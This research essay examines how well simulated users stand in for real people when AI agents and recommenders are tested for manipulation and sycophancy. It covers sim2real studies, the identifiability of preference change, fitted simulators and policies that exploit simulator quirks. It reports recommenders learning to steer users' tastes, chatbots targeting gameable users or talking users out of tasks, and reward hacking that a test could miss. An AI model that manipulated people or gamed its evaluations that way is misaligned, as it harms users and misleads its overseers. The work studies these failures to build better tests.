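*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer service tasks from a standard benchmark, such as booking a flight or returning an order. It compared them with 31 language-model simulators talking to the same AI agent. The paper scored similarity from 0 to 100, combining how the customers behaved, how often the agent succeeded and how the customers rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to imitate people did no better.

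The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-5.1 and the human customers rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for being human-like and higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

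Overly positive feedback doesn't necessarily distort a manipulation test. Training in the therapy experiments depended only on how replies ranked, so raising every rating equally would make no difference. A simulated user who doesn't get annoyed is a bigger problem. A real customer might punish a pushy or evasive agent, so a patient simulated one makes those tactics look less risky than they are, which leads to false alarms. But if ratings are already near the maximum, flattery can't raise them much, and the test may miss it. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the behaviour by telling GPT-5-mini how real customers differ. Some features improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

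In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the retail tasks from the same benchmark. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. The agent's success with real customers differed from its success with simulated ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

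Part of each gap may come from how the researchers sorted tasks, which was by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. If the agent failed a task all five times, it would probably do better in a sixth run, whoever played the customer. This can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups were compared with the same simulated runs. The agent did worse with the second group, succeeding 39.4% of the time instead of 50.6%, and the tests with a generic simulated customer didn't reveal this. Such tests could also miss manipulation if it worked mainly on people whose way of speaking the simulator doesn't reproduce.

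Seshadri and colleagues also attributed 62% of failed conversations with real people to the customer alone, compared with 40% of those with simulators. The difference arises because real people misunderstand instructions or follow only some of them. A system could learn to exploit that confusion by practising on real people, but not on simulated users who rarely get confused.

#### Pushing back for the wrong reason

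A simulated user can push back about as often as real people do, but against the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' next messages with ones written by a simulator, GPT-6 Luna, in 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations. In each conversation, the chatbot had just challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while the simulator pushed back after 27.1% of each.

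It was responding mostly to whether the chatbot was right, as judged by another language model:

| What the chatbot did | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19% | 21% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsed the user's view, correctly | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsed the user's view, incorrectly | 12% | 58% |

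In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, whereas the simulated user, which was supposed to hold the same view, explained what was wrong with it.

The last row matters most for a test of sycophancy. Real users seldom object when a chatbot endorses their mistakes, so training on their approval can reinforce this behavior. This simulator objects more than half the time, so a chatbot trained on its reactions could learn to avoid endorsing false claims and pass the test, then become sycophantic when trained on real users' reactions.

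Challenges raised the rate of pushback from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 by at least as much as they did for real users, but both models pushed back far too often overall, after 50% and 43% of challenges respectively. Correcting how often a simulator pushes back may not make that rate change for the same reasons as real users' does, and vice versa. When Huang showed GPT-6 Luna examples of real users' replies, its overall rate came closer to theirs, but it still pushed back as often after endorsements as after challenges.

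The simulator did better when told to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed. It corrected its own side less often, but still disputed about half of the challenges that the judge considered wrong. Since the instruction named the behaviour Huang was measuring, the simulator may just have been following that instruction.

Language models also labelled the pushback, so the exact rates are uncertain. The main comparison leaves out users who stopped replying. In a smaller sample that included them, real users left slightly more often after a challenge, while the simulator left slightly more often after an endorsement. A company that wants people to keep talking can lose users through honest disagreement, and a test on this simulator would not show this loss.

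## Can a simulated user be fitted to real data?

If prompted language models don't change their minds as people do, researchers can instead try to learn how preferences change from records of real behaviour, which companies have in large quantities. But these records contain only what people chose, and very different kinds of user can make the same choices.

Suppose a log shows that people who clicked on one chess video are more likely than others to click on the next. The first video may have made them like chess more, or they may have liked chess all along and the first click only revealed it. It's also possible that their tastes stayed the same but their choice model changed, for instance because they began choosing more carefully.

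*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) studies the first two explanations using data on married women's employment. Women who had worked before were more likely to work later. Working may have changed their wages, skills or preferences, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or the women may have differed all along in unmeasured ways, which would make the dependence spurious. Among women past their childbearing years, Heckman found that past work still mattered after he allowed for such differences, but that methods that handled them badly greatly overstated its effect. A simulated user fitted with the same mistake would be too easy to influence.

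Heckman also allows for unmeasured differences between people that change over time regardless of what they choose. This assumption fit his data better than assuming permanent differences did. For a recommender's users, such drift would be the natural change that a test has to separate from the recommender's influence.

The third explanation is hard to rule out because, in the conditional logit described earlier, only the product of β and an item's value affects the choice. Suppose a user picks the better of two items 73% of the time in January and 88% of the time in June. She may now value it twice as much, or her β may have doubled. Adding more items doesn't help if all her tastes have strengthened in proportion.

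### Two users that a click log can't separate

Sometimes no amount of data can settle the question. Imagine two populations of users and one item.

In the first population, each user has a Pólya urn, which starts with one ball marked "click" and one marked "skip". Whenever the recommender shows the item, the user draws a ball at random, gives the response marked on it, and returns the ball with another of the same kind. Each response therefore makes the same response more likely next time.

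In the second population, each user has a click rate that never changes. The rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

After k clicks in n showings, an urn contains k + 1 click balls out of n + 2, so the probability that the user clicks next is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

In the second population, the user's record is evidence about her click rate. Averaging over all possible rates, each weighted by how probable it makes the record, gives the same formula. After two clicks and a skip, for example, the probability of another click is 3/5 in both populations. The probability of getting that record is also the same in both, 1/12. For the urn it is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and for the fixed rates it is the average of p²(1 − p) over all possible click rates p.

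Since the two populations match at every step, they also match over whole histories, even if the recommender adapts its schedule to earlier responses, such as by dropping the item after three skips. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) states the general problem. Fitting a recommender means finding the model that makes the observed interactions most probable, so even infinite data can't distinguish between two models that predict the same interactions. The modeller's assumptions then determine which part of a preference counts as stable.

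The recommender changes the urn users but not the users with fixed rates. The urn users all start out the same, and repeated showings change them until some click almost every time and others almost never. Yet the same policy earns the most clicks from both populations, so nobody can tell from the clicks or the policy whether the recommender has shaped people's tastes or only discovered them.

The difference affects the recommender's reward once it can do something that isn't in the log. Suppose it can play the item automatically, and each automatic play adds a click ball as a chosen click would. After five automatic plays, an urn user clicks with probability 6/7, or 86%. Users with fixed rates still click with an average probability of 50%. A recommender rewarded for later clicks therefore has an incentive to force the item on the first population but not the second, and the old log doesn't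 contain enough information to distinguish the two.

### Experiments that can separate them

A researcher could also use automatic play to test how watching an item affects later clicks, by playing it to a randomly chosen half of users and comparing the two halves. This works if watching an item that plays automatically affects people in roughly the same way as watching one they chose.

Gaps in time can also help distinguish the urn user from a user with a fixed click rate, if the changes in preference fade. After eight clicks in ten showings, both models predict a 75% chance of another click. If a month without the item removes all the added balls, the urn user's chance returns to 50%, while the fixed-rate user's stays at 75%. If the added balls never disappear, both stay at 75% and the gap doesn't help.

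A third option is to test whether seeing one item changes how people respond to another. If tastes are fixed, the order in which people see items can't change their average response. So if showing item A to a random group changes how often that group clicks on item B, fixed tastes can't fully explain the change. This test would miss some effects. For example, if A and B shared one urn, the data would again be identical to data from a user with a single fixed click rate for both items.

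Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, ran an experiment of this kind on people recruited online. In sessions of less than half an hour, participants read comics from five series and rated each one from 1 to 9. Two groups saw each series equally often but in a different order, and their average ratings for one series differed by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). The researchers chose comics partly because most people don't have strong opinions about them, so the effect could be smaller for music. The result is good evidence against fixed responses, but it doesn't show what rule a simulated user should follow instead. Readers may have grown bored, or judged each comic against the previous one, without any lasting change in taste.

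Interventions can also reveal whether a user's judgement is biased. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who tries different options and learns which ones tend to turn out well. Suppose an option turns out well 40% of the time, but she perceives half of her bad experiences as good. The option then seems to her to turn out well 70% of the time, and her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user for whom it really does. Someone who sees only the choices can only guess which user is biased.

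They prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was already confident enough dismisses the failures and keeps choosing it. The test can't detect a user whose only bias is overlooking some of her good experiences, because she reacts to a run of bad ones just as an unbiased user would. It also requires deliberately giving people bad experiences.

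#### Predicting choices without explaining them

A model can be useful without determining why people's choices change. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor et al., 2025) fits a choice model to data on two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. The model calculates each user's current tastes from their viewing history and adds a bonus for titles that Netflix recommends. To estimate this bonus, the researchers assume that Netflix's recommendations are as good as random once they account for what its algorithm knew about the user.

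Zielnicki and colleagues checked their model against an experiment that randomly changed how prominently Netflix recommended different categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results, which is strong evidence about the immediate effect of recommendations. But they cite Heckman's problem and say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating changes in preferences from preferences that were already there. In a model like theirs, watching a documentary changes the user's estimated tastes whether it changed her actual tastes or only revealed more about them. Anyone who used the model as a simulated user in a manipulation test could mistake new information about a person's tastes for a change in them.

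### Learning preference dynamics from past choices

Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate, before deploying a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. They tested it on the hand-built users described earlier, but gave the estimator only the lists of items shown and the users' choices, as in a real log.

Carroll and colleagues use a hidden Markov model as their ideal benchmark. The user has an internal state that nobody observes, which changes at each step depending on what the recommender shows. If the rule for these changes is known, the standard equations give the exact probability of each possible state after any history, and no estimator can do better with the same data.

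In practice the rule is unknown, so they trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, to approximate the same calculation:

1. The network reads the history of lists and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. An assumed choice model turns this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list.
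3. Training adjusts the network to make the user's actual pick more probable.

They trained the network on 7,500 ten-step histories and checked it on another 2,500. To predict the effect of a new recommender, they let the recommender choose a list, sampled the user's choice from the network's prediction, added both to the history and repeated these steps. They averaged many such runs, called rollouts, to estimate how preferences would change across the population.

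The method's main weakness is that it assumes a choice model. Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is nearly unavoidable, because learning the choice model and the preference dynamics together from choices alone seemed too difficult, especially when nobody knows how many dimensions a person's internal state has. They also point out that earlier work on preference shifts assumed the entire preference dynamics.

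#### How well it worked

With the correct choice model, the network predicted preferences nearly as well as the ideal benchmark. It also did well when the choice model was moderately wrong, with incorrect values of the consistency parameter β across the range of tastes. Larger errors in β made the results worse. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less accurately, so researchers with real data could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts best.

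This check can't catch every mistake because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, different distributions over preferences can imply the same choices. In the urn example, after two clicks and a skip, the network could put all its probability on a click rate of 60% or spread it over many rates that average 60%, and its prediction for the next click would be the same. In their experiments, the form they chose for the network's output was enough to recover good estimates. With real people, nobody could check whether the estimates were good, because the true preferences are unknown.

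The training data were also easier to learn from than data from real recommenders, which show people what they are already likely to choose. The recommenders that generated the training data picked their lists at random, which removes much of the difficulty of separating what users like from what they were shown.

Carroll and colleagues then used the learned model to score recommenders. The table gives the total of the three scores described earlier: engagement, fit with initial tastes, and fit with the tastes users would have had under random recommendations. Totals labeled "true" are calculated from the hand-built users.

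| Where the recommender was trained | Penalty for shifting tastes? | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the hand-built users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| On the hand-built users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| In the learned model | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| In the learned model | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly put both penalised recommenders far ahead of both unpenalised ones, which is the comparison a company would care about most. But they put the two penalised recommenders, whose true scores were close, in the wrong order.

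The estimated sizes of the gaps were much less reliable, and the errors made the harmful recommenders look better than they were. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the hand-built users, the true gap between engagement and fit with natural-shift tastes was 8.58 points. The estimate from the learned model was 3.53, which missed more than half of the effect the test was meant to measure. A company that investigated only recommenders with an estimated gap above a fixed threshold could easily let this one through.

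Carroll and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. Curmei and colleagues left estimation from real data to future work. They also warn that changes in users can distort a recommender's estimates of what items are like, because recommenders usually learn about items and users' tastes from the same clicks.

### Testing a fitted simulator on YouTube Music

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, a Google study by Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), has gone furthest in comparing a fitted simulator with later results from a real service. It simulated new YouTube Music users during sign-up, when the app shows them artists and they select the ones they like.

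The simulator has two parts, both neural networks trained on logs. The first generates a user's tastes as a list of favourite artists, based on what real people listened to in the weeks after they signed up. The second uses these tastes and the session so far to predict whether the user will select the next artist and whether they will continue the session. The simulated users then interacted with YouTube Music's production software.

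The researchers trained the simulator on data from one method of choosing artists, then used it to predict the effects of a new method. The table shows the percentage change from the old method, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76 (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25 (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36 (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.31) |
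| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17 (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78 (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer than the live experiment to what happened after launch, though the intervals overlap. Its narrower intervals are less of an advantage than they seem because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, simulating more users reduces random noise but not errors in the model.

They also compared three versions of another method. The simulation ranked them in the same order as a large live test for the number of artists selected, but not for the number shown. A random guess would get the order right one time in six, and the differences were all within the margin of error, so neither result is strong evidence of how accurate the simulation is.

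The study shows that a fitted simulator can predict small effects of a new policy that resembles the old one. Hsu and colleagues say the results can be trusted only if the two policies are similar and the training data is varied. A policy that has learned to manipulate people would probably fail the similarity condition, since its value comes from doing something the old policy didn't.

This simulator draws each user's musical tastes before the session starts, and nothing the recommender does can alter them. The recommender can affect only the user's state within the session, such as their patience with the questions. That is a sensible simplification for a sign-up screen that people use once, but it means the simulator can't be used to test whether a recommender would learn to change users' tastes.

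Even the starting tastes may not be independent of the recommender. The researchers inferred them from what people played after signing up, which depended partly on YouTube Music's recommendations. They expect this effect to shrink over a longer period, as people search and explore for themselves. That is reasonable if recommendations only affect what people hear. But if recommendations also change what people like, data from a longer period would include more of that change, and the researchers would be counting it as the user's original taste.

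Regularly refitting the simulator doesn't necessarily correct its mistakes. According to *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), if people's responses change only for an action that the simulator's best policy never takes, the data collected under that policy may never reveal the change. The system can then keep earning less reward than it could, however often its designers refit the simulator. In a manipulation test, that action could be a kind of message to which users have become vulnerable.

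### Simulators trained to pass for real users

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits conversational simulators to real data by rewarding them for being hard to tell apart from people. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads a real user's past messages and the current conversation, then writes that user's next message. A larger model compares this message with the one the user actually wrote and rates, from 1 to 7, which seems more likely to be real. The simulator's reward rises with this rating up to 5 and does not increase further. The researchers added this cap because, in early experiments, simulators had learned to seem more human to the larger model than the real users did.

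They then showed people both messages and asked which was real. People picked the simulated message 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the 57% means that the simulated chat messages fitted people's idea of the user slightly better than the real ones did, not that the chat simulator was more accurate.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, judge whole conversations instead of single messages. They train their simulator, UserLM-2.0, against a small detector meant to distinguish its side of a conversation from a real user's. When the detector was fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps. By their criteria, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations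 were both natural and faithful to the assigned task, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The naturalness test was fairly lenient, since a conversation passed if it fooled any one of three detectors.

As with prompted models, a simulated user that sounds like a person may not change its preferences the way a person does. Someone might say "Good point, I hadn't thought of that" because she has changed her mind or because she wants to end the conversation. Wang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their simulator's reasoning resembles a person's.

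Better judges wouldn't solve this. In the urn example, even a judge with every user's complete click history couldn't tell the two populations apart. Similarly, a conversational simulator could match every recorded conversation perfectly and still respond wrongly to an assistant that tries something new. In Wang and colleagues' test, the simulator only has to produce the next message in a real conversation, so the test doesn't check what the user would have said if the assistant had flattered her or lied.

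Gul and colleagues' training also discourages the simulator from giving up part of its goal. The simulator receives the goal at the start, earns more reward for communicating more of it, and loses reward if it ends the conversation early. It would therefore score badly if the assistant talked it out of part of the task, which is what the booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to do to its users.

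Another error can arise when researchers ask a simulator for conversations with a particular outcome. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives an example where half of users make request A and half make request B. The old assistant succeeds with all A requests and half of B requests, so two thirds of its successful conversations start with A. A stricter assistant succeeds with 50% of A requests and 10% of B requests, raising A's share to five sixths. A simulator that had learned the old data perfectly would still start two thirds of successful conversations with A, because its model of users includes the old assistant's behaviour.

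A more convincing check would randomly assign real people to assistants that use different strategies, and measure their beliefs or tastes before the conversations, immediately after and some weeks later. Researchers could fit the simulator to the results for some of the strategies and see whether it predicts the effects of one they left out. They could ethically run this experiment for flattery or one-sided evidence on low-stakes topics, but not for the strategies that matter most, such as encouraging a relapse or building up a delusion over months. For those, the simulator's predictions would have to rest on milder cases.

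## How much do the findings depend on the users assumed?

If the data can't determine how people change, whoever builds a simulated user has to pick some of the numbers, and a different pick can reverse the result. In the two-item example from the beginning, one showing of the steering item raises the user's click rate for it from 0.1 to 0.6, while her rate for the pleasing item stays at 0.4. That 0.6 is an invented number. If r stands for her click rate after the change, always steering earns more over H steps than always pleasing when

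(r − 0.4) × (H − 1) > 0.3.

The left side is what steering gains after the first step, and the right side is what it loses at that step. For comparison with the last column, always pleasing earns 4.0 clicks over ten steps.

| Click rate after the change (r) | Steps needed before steering pays | Clicks from steering over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Never pays | 3.70 |
| 0.45 | 8 | 4.15 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4.60 |
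| 0.60 | 3 | 5.50 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 7.30 |

A five-step test would find an incentive to steer a user with a rate of 0.5 but not one with a rate of 0.45.

The rate also affects how easily a learner can find the strategy. At 0.45, steering yields an average of only 0.15 extra clicks over ten steps. Because clicks are random, someone comparing the two policies would need about 840 sessions of each before the difference was twice its standard error. At 0.6, eight or nine of each would be enough. The same noise affects a learning algorithm, so with limited training it might steer the user at 0.6 but not the one at 0.45, even though steering increases clicks from both.

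### When only some users are susceptible

Suppose some users change as described, with a rate of 0.6, and the rest click the steering item with probability 0.1 however often they see it. Over ten steps, a recommender that always steers gets 5.5 clicks from a susceptible user and 1.0 from a resistant one, while one that always pleases gets 4.0 from either. If the recommender can't tell the two groups apart, steering everyone gets more clicks than pleasing everyone only when more than two thirds of users are susceptible. With a rate of 0.45, more than 95% would have to be susceptible.

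If a cue reliably identifies the susceptible users, steering them benefits the recommender however few they are, because it can still please everyone else. That is why a chatbot in the therapy experiments could benefit from targeting the 2% of users who were gameable. The cue can be imperfect, as long as more than two thirds of the users it picks out are susceptible. When only 2% of users are susceptible, this means wrongly picking out no more than about 1% of the others.

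A recommender can also create its own cue by showing everyone the steering item twice, then continuing to steer only those who click the second time. This strategy gets about 4.9 clicks from a susceptible user and 3.2 from a resistant one, so it gets more clicks than pleasing everyone if at least about half of users are susceptible. A test that gives the system no cues and no time to probe could therefore miss manipulation that would increase clicks on a real platform.

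### Choices that decided published results

The table lists five choices that changed the outcome of simulations.

| Choice | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Update rule | Random articles made Rossi and colleagues' averaging readers more moderate, but random items split Hązła and colleagues' users into opposite camps |
| Choice model | A recommender rewarded for clicks polarised Kasirzadeh and Evans' users, who click more once polarised, but barely moved Sparr's, who click on whatever is close to their views |
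| Starting preferences | Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender polarised left-wing and right-wing users but gave centrists what they already liked |
| Horizon | In Mladenov and colleagues' environment, showing only Choc earns more than showing only Kale over 20 steps, and less over 30 |
| Learning algorithm | In Krueger and colleagues' test game, copying the best learners led many to a long-run strategy that ordinary myopic learners almost never found |

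Changing how strongly users update their opinions can affect the size of a result more than its pattern. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) simulates 500 users over 1,000 steps. In the main simulations, users have a susceptibility of 0.9, which leaves them only mildly attached to their starting opinions. When the researchers repeated every simulation with a susceptibility of 0.2, the recommender's impact was much smaller, but the qualitative pattern was similar. They also tried two distributions of starting opinions, one neutral and one with two peaks. They didn't vary how consistently users choose, so their results could still depend on the choice model.

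Whether manipulation increases clicks can depend on whether the change in the user's preferences is reversible. Kasirzadeh and Evans' rule has no way for polarisation to reverse, so in the earlier calculation, seven right-wing articles raised the strong left user's total from 12 clicks to about 18. Suppose instead that a fifth of the increase in her click probability faded at each later step. Even if she still reached the maximum of 0.75, the same sequence would earn about 11.6 clicks, fewer than the 12 from showing her left-wing articles throughout.

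Discounting may explain a result in a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pantea, 2022). Pantea trained two algorithms in RecSim on users whose interests shift as they consume items. Neither learned to guide users towards better items when doing so reduced short-term reward. Pantea links this to the discount factor of 0.5, which gives a reward ten steps away about 0.1% of the weight of an immediate one. This is plausible, since steering in the two-item example is worthwhile only when the discount factor is above 0.6. But Pantea tried no other value, so the experiment can't confirm it.

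The two algorithms also performed very differently on the same users. FullSlateQ learns a separate value for each of the 90 ordered pairs of items it could show, while SlateQ learns a value for each item and combines them. When users' interests changed quickly, SlateQ got 14% more engagement than random recommendations and FullSlateQ only 1% more. If FullSlateQ were the only algorithm tested for manipulation, it might seem safe just because it learned poorly.

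Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation combined several of these assumptions. Its users chose most consistently around two sets of tastes, and more consistently around the one farther from their starting tastes. If they had been equally consistent around both, the recommender would have had little to gain by moving them to the farther one. Users also had to pick something every time.

Carroll and colleagues also limited the recommender to six kinds of feed, each concentrated around a different direction, to make training easier. None of the six was the even mix of content that defined their natural-shift baseline, so a recommender trying to follow that baseline could only approximate it. They acknowledged that they chose the design so that the incentive to manipulate would show, and that it won't show in every real setting. They also noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative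 influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Critiques of simulation studies

Results can also depend on how researchers measure the outcome. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe trying to replicate a 2018 simulation study co-written by Allison Chaney. The original study found that recommenders make people's behaviour more alike than it would be under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true tastes. It paired each user with a similar one and measured how much the items they had consumed overlapped.

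The original study chose these pairs using the recommender's own estimates of people's tastes, which changed whenever it retrained. Winecoff and colleagues at first used people's true tastes instead. Both methods are reasonable, and the two versions differed by one line of code out of hundreds. But with pairs based on true tastes, two common types of recommender made people less alike than the ideal recommender did, the opposite of the published result.

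Four simulations of filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content, produced different findings about the cause. Two suggested that feedback loops in the recommender caused the narrowing. The other two attributed it to users' own preferences and behaviour, and one of these found that recommendations could prevent it. The studies simulated different users, but they also measured different things. Some measured whether each person's consumption became narrower over time, and others whether different people became more alike. A recommender can broaden what each person consumes while making people more alike, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

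Manipulation tests have a similar problem, since Zhu and colleagues counted as manipulation what Ie and colleagues counted as a benefit. Winecoff and colleagues recommend that every study report a few shared measures alongside its own and publish its code. They needed months to reproduce the core findings of two simulations, even though both papers described their methods in detail.

Chaney (2021), in *Recommendation System Simulations*, notes that some papers don't fully specify their choice model, although simple changes to it may drastically alter the results. One such change is to the balance between taste and randomness. A simulated user always picks her favourite if tastes count for too much, and picks at random if they count for too little. Another change is to have her take the first item that is good enough instead of comparing everything on offer. Chaney suggests that this may be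 the best model for recommendations, since nobody can compare a whole catalogue. A recommender could then change what she picks just by reordering the list.

Chaney also objects that simulated users usually have no alternative to the recommender. Real people search, ask friends and leave, and Chaney cites an estimate that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would happen without recommendations. Leaving out these alternatives makes the recommender look more influential than it is. In the two-item example, steering over ten steps is no longer worthwhile if the first steering item has more than a 28% chance of driving the user away permanently. But alternatives don't always weaken the recommender's influence, since someone who has just acquired a taste for conspiracy videos might also search for more of them.

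*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a more recent study of feedback loops in recommenders, also notes that modelling choices critically shape what simulations find.

### Several simulated users, one recommender

Researchers can check some of this dependence directly by testing one recommender on different users. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* did so with a large production system that chooses from millions of items. Three of the simulated users have no tastes. One picks at random from the ten recommended items, one favours items near the top of the list, and one always takes the top item. Each starts from one random item, and the researchers track how popular the items it consumes are, as a percentile of all items.

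| | Picks at random | Favours the top | Always takes the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in popularity at the first recommendation, in percentile points | 33.5 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| Average popularity percentile after 50 steps | 82.8 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Runs in which popularity trended upwards | 41% | 41% | 31% |

The recommender's tendency to recommend popular items therefore barely depends on which of these users the researcher assumes. However, individual runs varied a lot. After the initial jump, popularity fell slightly on average but rose in 31% to 41% of runs.

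Giving the users tastes made more difference. Users who liked popular items soon received the most popular ones, whichever item came first. For users who avoided popular items, the popularity of the first item still affected the results after 20 steps. In a separate test on film ratings, what users said about items after choosing them affected later recommendations more than the choices did. A test that varies only the choice model could miss this.

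These users' tastes can't change, so the study doesn't test for manipulation incentives. But it does make a good case for deliberately simulating unusual people. If a few people are prone to skipping meals for dessert, it is worth knowing whether a food recommender that treats the average user well would encourage them to do so.

### Is one plausible user enough?

Someone could reply that if a standard algorithm learns to manipulate even one user who could plausibly exist, then such algorithms can learn manipulation, however many other users resist it. Kasirzadeh and Evans claim little more than this. They say their simulation shows that a recommender can exploit its influence on users, but helps less in understanding how this would appear in a real setting.

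Winecoff and colleagues defend deliberately simple simulations on similar grounds. Their example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people's preference for neighbours like themselves is enough to divide a neighbourhood. Almost nothing else in the model resembles a real city, and adding realistic detail could have obscured the cause of the segregation.

This reply works for claims about what is possible, if the user is plausible. But an existence proof can't show how common or how strong manipulation would be.

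Someone proposing a safeguard has to test a far wider range of simulated users than someone demonstrating a danger, because a penalty that stops a recommender from manipulating one user may still fail with another. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that a customer service agent's success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

### Reporting where manipulation pays

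A sound test would have five parts:

1. Use several update rules, including one under which users average what they see, one under which disagreement repels them, and one under which changes fade.
2. Vary the strength of the change, the share of susceptible users, the choice model, the horizon and the discount factor over wide ranges.
3. Train the same algorithm on users who are identical except that the system can't change them.
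4. Compare the trained policy with a good policy that doesn't manipulate.
5. Report the range of assumptions under which manipulation pays, and the range in which the algorithm actually learned it.

Repeating a simulation with new random numbers doesn't show how much its results depend on its assumptions. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty from random variation between runs from uncertainty about which settings match the world. A thousand runs with r at 0.6 would reduce only the first kind. Fitting the simulator to data can reduce the second kind but not eliminate it. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) recommends simulating extreme conditions as well as plausible ones, to learn which conditions lead to which system behavior.

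The no-influence control is straightforward for users built from equations, but much harder when a language model plays the user. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) examines whether differences between conditions in such experiments can be interpreted causally, and treats the problem as confounding, meaning that something besides the intended condition also changes. For example, if a researcher adds "your opinions never change" to the prompt, the model may also play someone older, ruder or less educated, and any of these traits could cause a difference in the trained system's behaviour. Restoring the user's original memory and profile after every turn is safer, although it also makes the user forget the conversation.

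Tests that simulate users with language models also need to use several different models for this. Seshadri and colleagues recommend this for ordinary evaluations, and it is especially important here because changing the simulated user can change which persuaders look most dangerous.

The non-manipulative baseline shows how much the system gains by manipulating. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their polarising policy with random recommendations and with a simple policy that earned nearly as many clicks. Without the second comparison, the polarising policy would have looked far more valuable than it was.

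For the two-item example, the fifth part would report that steering increases total reward over ten steps if the user's click rate after the change is above about 0.43. A single run at 0.6 would show only that steering can do so. If a later experiment measured the click rate in real people, readers could compare it with the threshold without rerunning the simulation.

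## When does a policy exploit the simulator and not a human weakness?

Even a carefully chosen simulated user can have simulator artifacts, which are quirks in its program that no real person shares. A policy can earn reward by exploiting these quirks.

Suppose people rate a chatbot's honest answers 6 out of 10 and its flattering answers 7. A simulated user gives the same ratings, except that it gives 10 to any answer laid out as a numbered list. A chatbot trained on this user will learn to write lists. Approval will rise by four points without the answers getting any better, so the test will raise a false alarm about a tactic that wouldn't work on people. The test will also miss the real danger of flattery, which would work on people. Learning to flatter would not raise the chatbot's ratings, because a list already gets the maximum.

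A test also misses the danger when the simulated user lacks the human weakness, as with the users described earlier who are too hard to influence.

### Higher training reward, worse performance

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest experiment on this problem in *LOGIGEN*. They trained an agent, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, on customer service tasks such as booking business travel within company rules. The agent talked to a user played by DeepSeek-V3.2 and changed records in a database. Its reward depended on how close the database came to the correct final state, so the simulated user couldn't award points. But the user could still make a task easier, for instance by giving away a hint.

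The researchers ran the experiment with two versions of the user that differed only in temperature, which controls how random a language model's wording is. If a model gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1.0, it picks the more likely word 98% of the time at 0.1. The user at 0.1 is therefore much more predictable.

| | Trained with user at 0.1 | Trained with user at 1.0 |
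|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user | Stable | Stable |
| Tested with GPT-4.1 as the user | Retail score peaked around steps 600 to 700, then fell sharply | Stable or improving, and eventually higher |

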